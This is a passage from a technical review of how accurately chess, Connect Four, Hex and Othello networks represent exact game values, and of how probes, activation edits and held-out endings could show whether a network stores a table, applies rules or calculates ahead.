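| Easy midgame | 14 to 28 | Under 14 |
| Medium midgame | 14 to 28 | 14 to 28 |
| Easy endgame | 28 or more | Under 14 |

There are no hard midgame positions, and no medium or hard endgame positions, because the board holds only 42 discs. Comparing all openings with all endgames would therefore mix the effects of phase and difficulty. Comparing easy openings with easy endgames avoids this.

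Boige and colleagues plot the errors for both test sets and for the subsets but don't tabulate them, so they give no figure for how much the errors differ between near-perfect and random play. They report that value iteration, the method that learns from the best reply instead of the game's result, had errors lower than or competitive with AlphaZero's at every phase and difficulty level. Its advantage in value accuracy therefore doesn't come from one favourable type of position.

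Once the subsets are balanced, the average error over the whole set no longer estimates the error in random games or in serious ones, because neither kind of game produces the phases and difficulties in those proportions. Each subset's result is also less precise because it is based on fewer positions. If the 1,500 positions were split equally, each subset would have 250, and a measured error rate of 10% would have a standard error of 1.9 percentage points.

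The Hex test is coarser, with 445 positions that all come from random play. Boige and colleagues didn't divide them by phase or difficulty because the labels took too long to compute. Their solver takes up to about a minute for a typical position. At a minute each, 445 labels would take more than seven hours, while 1,500 Connect Four labels take two and a half minutes at a tenth of a second each.

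The Hex result may therefore depend more on the choice of positions. Randomly placed stones can leave one side far ahead, and a single average doesn't show how the networks did in close positions. The solver can't give the number of moves remaining, but a researcher could sort positions by the number of stones on the board and by how long the solver took. Neumann and Gros used solving time in this way for Connect Four. However, solving time measures difficulty for a search program, and their results show that different positions may be difficult for a network.

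### Inputs that don't match the label

A test position can have the right label and still be given to the network in a form that was absent from its training data. The Connect Four and Hex networks of Boige and colleagues avoid this problem because their only input is each player's current stones, whereas chess networks usually take more than the current pieces as input.

The most serious mismatch is that tablebase positions come without a game history. Silver and colleagues filled AlphaZero's history inputs with zeros for times before the start of the game, so in training a completely blank history could occur only with the opening position. A tablebase position with a blank history combines a nearly empty board with an input that normally means the game has just begun. Leela avoids this because its default setting, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, is to make up the missing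 positions when a game starts from a non-standard position.

A missing history can greatly change the output. *How Leela uses history planes* (Cooke, 2018) describes a middlegame position in which Leela lost its queen when given only the current board, but castled safely when also given the preceding moves. The mistake allowed a bishop move that pinned the queen, and the policy head gave that reply a probability of 19.3% with the history and 0.31% without it. Cooke suggested that the network used the history to identify which squares the opponent's last move had newly protected. A different last move that protected the same square gave a similar result, 18.4% against 0.74%. When the last move didn't protect that square, the probability was tiny with or without the history. This is one position and an early network, but it shows that a blank history can produce a blunder that the network would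 not make in a real game.

Such large effects seem to be uncommon. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tried three substitutes for Leela's real history: zeros, copies of the current position, and a made-up sequence of legal positions. Most outputs changed little, but some changed a lot, and the researchers couldn't identify why. This is consistent with McGrath and colleagues' report that adding earlier positions improved AlphaZero only marginally. Uncommon effects can still matter when the network makes few mistakes. Leela's policy head made a mistake in about one in 430 of the four-piece positions that Haque and colleagues tested, so an artificial history that spoiled only one output in a thousand could cause a large share of those mistakes.

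One solution is to fine-tune the network to behave the same with or without history. The 2024 look-ahead study did this with Leela, and the new version was as strong as the original. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used this version too. But the original network may not make the same errors, and a probe's accuracy might also differ between the two. The other options are to take test positions from real games, where the true history is available, or to run each position with several histories and report how often the answer changes.

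Sadmine and colleagues set the count for the fifty-move rule to zero to match the tablebase, since a high count could make a correct network look wrong. But a count of zero conflicts with a history made of copies of the current position. After the first move of a real game, a count of zero means that the last move was a capture or a pawn move, so the previous position must have been different.

They also set the move number to 1. AlphaZero takes the total number of moves as an input, so it would receive a four-piece ending labelled as the first move of the game, which never happens in training. The setting is harmless for Leela because, according to *UniMaia* (2026), its inputs include the fifty-move count but not the total number of moves.

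Disabling castling shouldn't make a correct network look wrong, because the tablebase leaves it out too. Sadmine and colleagues also disabled *en passant* captures. The labels remain correct, but the test contains no positions where such a capture is available, so it can't detect mistakes in those positions.

### Do small games say anything about full ones?

Exact labels exist only for small games and late positions, so a network's accuracy there may be a poor guide to its accuracy elsewhere. In Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, Neumann and Gros found that larger networks predicted results better in late positions but worse in early ones. Beyond a certain size, the larger networks were also weaker players, so a researcher who tested only endings would have ranked them in the wrong order.

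The Oware errors are measured against the results of the agents' own games, not exact values, and the errors may be different in chess. Oware games converge on a small set of nearly empty boards, which the agents see repeatedly. Neumann and Gros point out that chess games can end in checkmate with many pieces left, so a chess network is less likely to concentrate on a few common endings.

The usual reply to the objection is that a small game tests the training method, not the whole agent. AlphaZero's value head learns from self-play results in both Connect Four and chess, so an experiment on Connect Four can show how training on those results affects the value estimates, though not how accurately a particular chess network evaluates middlegames.

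Even a finding about the method may not hold on a larger board. *Impartial Games* (2022) tested AlphaZero-style training on Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps. The programs became proficient on small boards, but on larger ones the value network did no better than random guessing. Nim is an extreme case because its exact value depends on whether certain totals are odd or even, so removing a single object can reverse the result. A network can't learn much from similar positions when their values are unrelated. The programs succeeded on small boards partly because the search could examine everything, and testing their moves alone might not have revealed this.

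Hex gives a more encouraging result. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) trained AlphaZero agents on a range of board sizes and measured them against perfect play. The relation between training computation and playing strength followed the same pattern across the sizes, although the time needed to get within 50 Elo rating points of perfect play grew roughly exponentially with board size. An agent at that level has an expected score of about 43% against a perfect player. On 9×9, the fastest agent reached it in about three hours on one graphics card. A researcher could therefore use small boards to predict strength on a somewhat larger one, but this doesn't establish that value errors or probe accuracies follow an equally regular pattern.

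Some networks can also play on a larger board without further training. *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021) found that networks trained on small boards often beat networks trained directly on the large one, in some cases winning every game. This comparison favours the small-board networks because the large-board ones usually had fewer rounds of training. Transfer from large boards to small ones worked less well, with win rates mostly below 50%. *AlphaViT* (2024) also found that weights from small boards were a useful starting point for larger ones, but its networks received additional training. Both studies measured playing strength, so they show that some useful learning transfers but not that the networks' values are accurate.

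For chess, the available evidence shows how errors change as pieces are added, and that change depends on which endings the researcher picks. In the tests by Haque and colleagues, the error rate of Leela's policy head was eight times as high in the single five-piece ending as in the four-piece ones. Pooling the counts that Sadmine and colleagues published for a wider range of endings gives error rates of 0.88% with four pieces and 1.69% with five, about double. The two studies used different networks and selection rules, so neither ratio can reliably predict the error rate with six pieces, let alone with 32.

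### What a study should report

A study should state where its positions came from and which ones it left out. If they came from games, it should also state who played the games, at what temperature, and whether repeated positions count once or each time they occur. For chess, it should also state how the researcher filled in the history and set the counters.

A study should report the numbers of wins, draws and losses separately for each ending or phase. It should also state how it measures difficulty, such as by moves remaining, decision depth or solving time, because "hard" can mean different things for a solver and a network.

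Most importantly, the study should give the error rate and the number of positions for every subset, in a table as well as a plot. Other researchers can then apply their own weights, as with the 0.8% and 4.6% for queen against rook, to calculate the error rate the same network would have on the mix of positions they care about.

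## Does a readable value show how the network computes and uses it?

A probe may be able to read the exact value from a layer even if later layers ignore it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, points out that a layer can contain leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. If the network does use the value, it could have looked it up in a stored table, applied rules about patterns on the board, or calculated ahead. Probe accuracy alone can't show whether the network uses the value or how it computes it, so a researcher has to change the network, its activations or its training data to find out.

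### Leaving a concept out of training

In chess, we can directly measure how much a piece of information matters by having a program trained without it play against one trained with it. Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, did this with the small evaluation network in Stockfish 15.1. They trained one version on a full set of positions and six others on restricted sets, each leaving out the positions where a particular concept applied. Each of the six then played 9,000 games against the version trained on the full set.

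| Positions left out of training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The researchers invented the last concept to be irrelevant, and leaving it out had no clear effect. They also fitted probes for all six concepts, using a million positions from human games. The bishop pair and the knight pair were almost equally easy to read from the full network, but leaving out the bishop pair lowered the Elo rating about twice as much as leaving out the knight pair. Probe accuracy therefore didn't show how much each of the two contributed to playing strength.

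Across the six concepts, a linear probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the Elo loss, below the 0.81 or so needed for statistical significance at the 5% level with so few concepts. A small neural network probe did slightly better, at 0.73. The drop in this probe's accuracy on the restricted network predicted the Elo loss best, with a correlation of 0.92. Subtracting an untrained network's score didn't help. That baseline can show whether training made a concept easier to read, but not whether the program needs the concept to play well.

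The restricted networks also show that a concept can be readable without having appeared in training. For the less important concepts, the probes were about as accurate on the restricted network as on the full one. For example, a probe can compute which side has the knight pair from the pieces on the board, which the network has to represent anyway.

Linear probes can also miss information that is present. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a separate network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and reconstruct the position from them. As training went on, the linear probe got worse at reading the queen's presence from these numbers, although the reconstructions showed that they still encoded it.

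An Elo loss can also reflect more than a concept's importance. The network that never saw a knight-pair advantage came to overvalue the second knight, so some of its Elo loss may come from misjudging unfamiliar positions. Pálsson and Björnsson warn that leaving out one concept may remove other useful information that tends to occur with it.

### Editing the value inside the network

Leaving a concept out of training doesn't work for the exact value, because every position has one. A network trained without won positions could hardly learn to win. The alternative is to edit the trained network's activations and check whether its output changes accordingly.

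Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's activations until a probe classified one disc as a different colour, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports that adding a linear probe's direction to the activations was enough to change the predictions. The model's predictions averaged 2.72 errors relative to the altered board before the edit and 0.10 after it. The model therefore uses the board information that the probe reads.

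Nobody appears to have done the same with an exact-value probe. The test could go as follows:

1. The researcher selects drawn positions that the probe classifies correctly, all with the same material, such as rook against rook.
2. The probe has one list of weights for "win" and one for "draw". Subtracting the second list from the first gives a direction $p$. Moving the activations $h$ along $p$ raises the win score relative to the draw score.
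3. The researcher makes the smallest edit that puts the win score ahead by a chosen amount $\alpha$. Taufeeque and colleagues derived the formula for their Sokoban network. With $c$ for the difference between the probe's two constant terms, it is

$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\; \alpha - p \cdot h - c)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\; p$$

4. The remaining layers run on $h'$, and the researcher records the value head's output and the move probabilities.
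5. The researcher repeats the test with edits of the same length in random directions.

Suppose the draw score leads by 1, the edit should make the win score lead by 1, and $p$ has length 2. The fraction is then $(1+1)/4 = 0.5$, so the edit is half of $p$ and has length 1. Each random edit must also have length 1.

If later layers use this direction to evaluate the position, the edit should raise the value head's output towards +1, and by much more than the random edits do. The reverse edit in a won position should lower the output.

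The chosen move is harder to test, because the exact value of a position doesn't identify a move. If the researcher edits the network's representation of a drawn position so that it reads as a win, the policy head's top move may change, but there is no correct move to compare it with. Editing the representation of the position after a move gives a clearer test. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and rates move A above move B. If the researcher edits the representation of the position after B so that it reads as lost for the opponent, the program should switch to B.

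Comparing an edit with edits along random directions is also a weak test. In a layer of AlphaZero's chess network, with 16,384 activations, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/128, so a random edit barely changes the activations along the directions that later layers use. A stricter test would compare the edit with one along another meaningful direction, such as that of a probe for the distance between the kings.

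If the probe reads the value head's estimate, even a successful edit may have changed only that estimate. To check, the researcher can take won positions that the probe classifies correctly but the value head scores as draws, remove the component of the activations along $p$, and see whether the value head's output falls. If it doesn't change, the value head probably wasn't using the information that the probe read.

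### When the edit has no effect

Taufeeque and colleagues show how much a probe's accuracy can differ from the success rate of edits made with it. The table gives the F1 score, an accuracy measure out of 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The last column gives the share of edits that changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits with the intended effect |
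|---|---|---|
| Direction in which each box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Next box the agent will push | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next target to receive a box | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box is fairly accurate, but editing along its direction rarely changes what the agent does. The box-direction edits work better, but still only half the time. Many of the failures come from edits that would have pushed a box into a dead end, which the network resists. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without an obvious dead end.

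Editing the value could fail in the same way, because the position on the board is still a draw and later layers may restore the original estimate from it. Pálsson and Björnsson describe earlier language-model experiments in which later layers recovered some of the removed information. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* gives one remedy, which is to edit several layers in sequence.

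Taufeeque and colleagues found that large edits could make the agent act randomly, while small ones had no effect. A researcher should therefore choose the edit size $\alpha$ on separate tuning positions.

Whether a network uses the information a probe can read also depends on the layer. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), edits to the last two layers of an Othello network didn't change its move, although probe accuracy was close to its peak there. The researchers suggest that the network chooses its move using the board information in the middle layers, so the copy in the last layers may come too late to affect the move.

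A layer can also affect a network's output even when probes can read little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, swapping in activations from another image changed the network's count, although probes could barely read the count there. In the final layer, the probes were accurate but the swaps had no effect. A weak value probe therefore does not prove that a layer plays no part in the evaluation.

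### Table, rule or calculation

A small game shows why correct values don't reveal how a program found them. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With no counters left, the player to move has lost.

| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

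One program could store this row as a table. Another could use the rule that the player to move loses if the number of counters is divisible by three. A third could try both moves, work out the value of each resulting pile and choose the better move.

If all three programs cover every pile in a test, they give the same outputs, so any score that depends only on the outputs and the labels, such as accuracy or average error, is the same for all of them. Adding test positions doesn't distinguish the programs if they agree on those too. A linear probe on the output can't distinguish them either, since it receives identical numbers from each program.

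Probes on earlier layers might give different results, but they would be hard to interpret. Suppose a network stores its table in a layer with one unit for each position. A probe on that layer can't predict the value of a held-out position, because that position's unit was never active while the researcher fitted the probe. One layer later, where the network has added up the units for each game outcome, a probe can be perfect. A sudden jump in accuracy between layers would therefore be consistent with a table, but a network could also spread the same table over many units, and accuracy could then rise more gradually.

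### Networks with a known mechanism

Garrido Merchán's 2026 study includes real networks whose mechanism is known, because a language model wrote every weight from a stated plan. One network plays a small version of Connect Four on a board with four columns and five rows, where three in a row wins. From each of the 104,399 reachable positions where the game isn't over, the network achieves the exact value however the opponent replies.

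The network combines rules with a table. Its basic unit outputs $\max(0, z)$, which is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when the player has a disc in two particular cells and 0 otherwise, then $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 only when both discs are there. Units like this detect winning moves, threats to block and similar patterns. The network scores each column, giving more urgent patterns much larger weights, so an immediate win outweighs everything less urgent.

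These rules choose a correct move in 103,648 positions, or 99.28%. The other 751 need overrides, which are units that respond to one exact position. If $s$ is the stored position as a list of $n$ zeros and ones, and $k$ of its entries are zero, the unit computes

$$\max\big(0,\; x \cdot (2s - 1) + k - (n - 1)\big)$$

For $s = (1, 0, 1)$, the input $(1, 0, 1)$ gives $2 + 1 - 2 = 1$. Changing the middle entry to 1 gives $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, as does any other single change. An active override outweighs all the rules.

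This network outputs a score for each move and has no value head, so a value probe would read something the network doesn't output. A separately built version is equally exact but has 57,995 weights instead of 62,363. Tests against the solver can't distinguish the two networks or show which positions in either one depend on an override, but changing the weights can. Switching off one override can affect the move in only one position, while switching off a rule can affect thousands.

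In the ending of king and rook against king, the side with the rook, White, wins all 175,168 legal positions in which it is White's turn to move. A value head that always output +1 would match every one of these labels regardless of the position, and a win/draw/loss probe would have only one class to predict.

The networks for this ending play very differently. The main one uses rules for giving mate, keeping the rook safe and confining the enemy king. It mates immediately in 84.9% of the positions where that is possible, but only 6.99% of its moves bring mate closer. In 3,000 games against a defender that always chose the reply worst for the network, it gave mate in 0.57% and lost the rook in more than half.

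Another language model built two networks for the same ending. One uses rules and forces mate against every defence from 8.66% of the positions. The other contains a tablebase's distances to mate and forces mate from every position in at most 16 moves. The 0.57% and 8.66% come from different tests, so we can't use them to tell which rules are better. Both results show that a network can rarely win even when it is in a won position every time.

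Distance labels or complete games would expose the rule-based networks, but they couldn't distinguish the tablebase network from one that calculated the shortest mate each time, because both would make equally good moves.

### Look-ahead in Leela

There is good evidence that Leela's network does some calculation when it chooses a move, even without tree search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, released in 2025 and since revised, looks for this calculation in the 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, which Leela solves at some layer but gets wrong in its output. It repeats three tests from the 2024 look-ahead study, which used puzzles that Leela solved.

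The first test is for finding squares that matter because of a future move. The researchers change the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that Leela gives the solution a much lower probability but a weaker network does not. They then run the original position through Leela and replace the activations for one square with those from the changed position. If this lowers the solution's probability, the information on that square mattered. In the middle and late layers, the square where the player's next move would land had an unusually large effect. In 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles tested this way, the effect was larger than for 95% of random squares.

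In the second test, the researchers cut a single connection in Leela's network, a transformer that uses attention heads to pass information between squares. One head has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares. They cut the one that carries information from the landing square of the player's next move to the landing square of the current move. They did this in puzzles where look-ahead was present and the correct move was still ranked first one layer before the end. This removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of those puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other 4,095 connections instead.

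In the third test, probes fitted to the activations predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones.

So the look-ahead seems to work even when Leela plays the wrong move. The proposed explanation is that late layers shift the output toward safe moves, which helps in most games but is wrong in these positions. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move. In a test of this explanation, pushing the activations in a direction that made the network respond less to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above what 50 random directions achieved.

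But with the push, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier solution to override. Part of the improvement may therefore come from making Leela more aggressive, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. The push also made Leela fail 129 puzzles it had been solving.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a similar error in another Leela network. White can mate in one move, but the network assigns that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the error to features that put too much weight on defence. This is a single position, but it supports the same explanation.

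### What the look-ahead tests leave open about value

The look-ahead tests measured the probability of a move, not the value head's output, so they don't show that Leela calculates values. The value head gave average win probabilities of 21.6% for forgotten puzzles and 63.0% for solved ones, which don't suggest that it looks far enough ahead to find the wins.

The 21.6% is close to the 23.0% that the network's move probabilities imply. More than half of that 23.0% comes from the solution move, which the policy head gives an average probability of 16.9%. After that move, the value head gives a 75.7% chance of winning.

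The agreement between 21.6% and 23.0% doesn't show that the value head evaluates each move and averages the results, because a head that had only learned that such positions often go wrong could output the same number.

The labels in this study are puzzle solutions, not tablebase values. Each puzzle has one clearly best line, but the other moves don't necessarily lose, and most of the positions have too many pieces for a tablebase. Some of the labels could be made exact, because the solution ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of those are mates in two, which a program can verify by trying every reply. Repeating the tests on these puzzles, and measuring the value head's output as well as the move probabilities, would tie the evidence much more closely to exact values.

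### Evidence that would separate the mechanisms

The game with counters shows what to look for. Suppose each program has been set up with piles of up to 12 counters.

| Test | Table | Rule | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pile of 13 | No answer | Correct | Correct if it can look far enough ahead |
| Larger and larger piles | No answer | Correct | Fails beyond a certain size |
| Change the value of 3 counters to a win, then ask about 4 | Still a win | Still a win | Becomes a loss |

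In the last test, a player with 4 counters can win only by leaving 3. If the calculating program wrongly treats 3 counters as a win for the opponent, it finds no winning move from 4. The other two programs never use the value of 3 to evaluate 4.

For chess, the equivalent of the pile of 13 is an ending left out of training. Leaving one out matters because any position with an exact value is one the network might have memorised. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts every position with seven or fewer pieces as potentially memorised, because tablebases include it. A network could plausibly store the king-and-rook ending, but not 18.4 terabytes of seven-piece tables.

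A random split of positions isn't enough, because near neighbours of the test positions would remain in the training set. A researcher also can't assume that a network has never seen an ordinary position. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) found that 10% of the positions in its chess model's test games were also in its training data. Almost all of these came from before move 20 or after move 50, and the later stages include the endings that tablebases cover.

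One way to withhold an ending is to train a network directly on exact values but leave out, for instance, every queen-against-rook position. If the network still evaluates that ending correctly, it can't be relying on stored answers for it. Failure would be less informative, because rules learned from other endings may not apply. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) found that a network trained to imitate chess games reliably made legal moves in very unfamiliar positions, but only partly adapted its strategy to chess variants. Knowledge of how the pieces move may carry over better than knowledge of who is winning.

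Sorting a network's errors by distance to mate could help show whether it calculates ahead or applies pattern rules. A network that calculates a fixed number of moves ahead should be accurate up to that distance and less accurate beyond it. A pattern rule has no such limit, although some patterns may be common only near the end of the game. Haque and colleagues found no such limit in their tests of Leela's policy head, but differences in how often each distance occurred in training may have hidden one. It would be better to compare positions that have the same material, were equally common in training, and differ only in distance to mate.

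The most specific evidence would come from editing what the network represents about later positions. A tablebase makes it easy to find pairs of endings for this, such as a won ending and a drawn one that differ only in the position of one king by a single square. The researcher could copy activations from the drawn ending into the won one, one square at a time, and measure the change in the value head's output. If the network uses its representations of later positions, copying the activations for a square that matters only because of a move two turns later should still have a large effect. As a control, the researcher would repeat the test on pairs where the king also moves one square but the result stays the same.

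Even this wouldn't fully exclude rules, because a rule can refer to a future square, as in "the opponent guards the square where the pawn will promote". A stricter test could use the recursion for the exact value, which takes only the best move. In a position with two separate ways to win, the value should change only when both are blocked. A network that adds up favourable patterns would lower its estimate after the first block. So would one that accurately predicts the results of a fallible player, who may now miss the only win left. The test therefore needs positions where the program almost always wins even with one route blocked.
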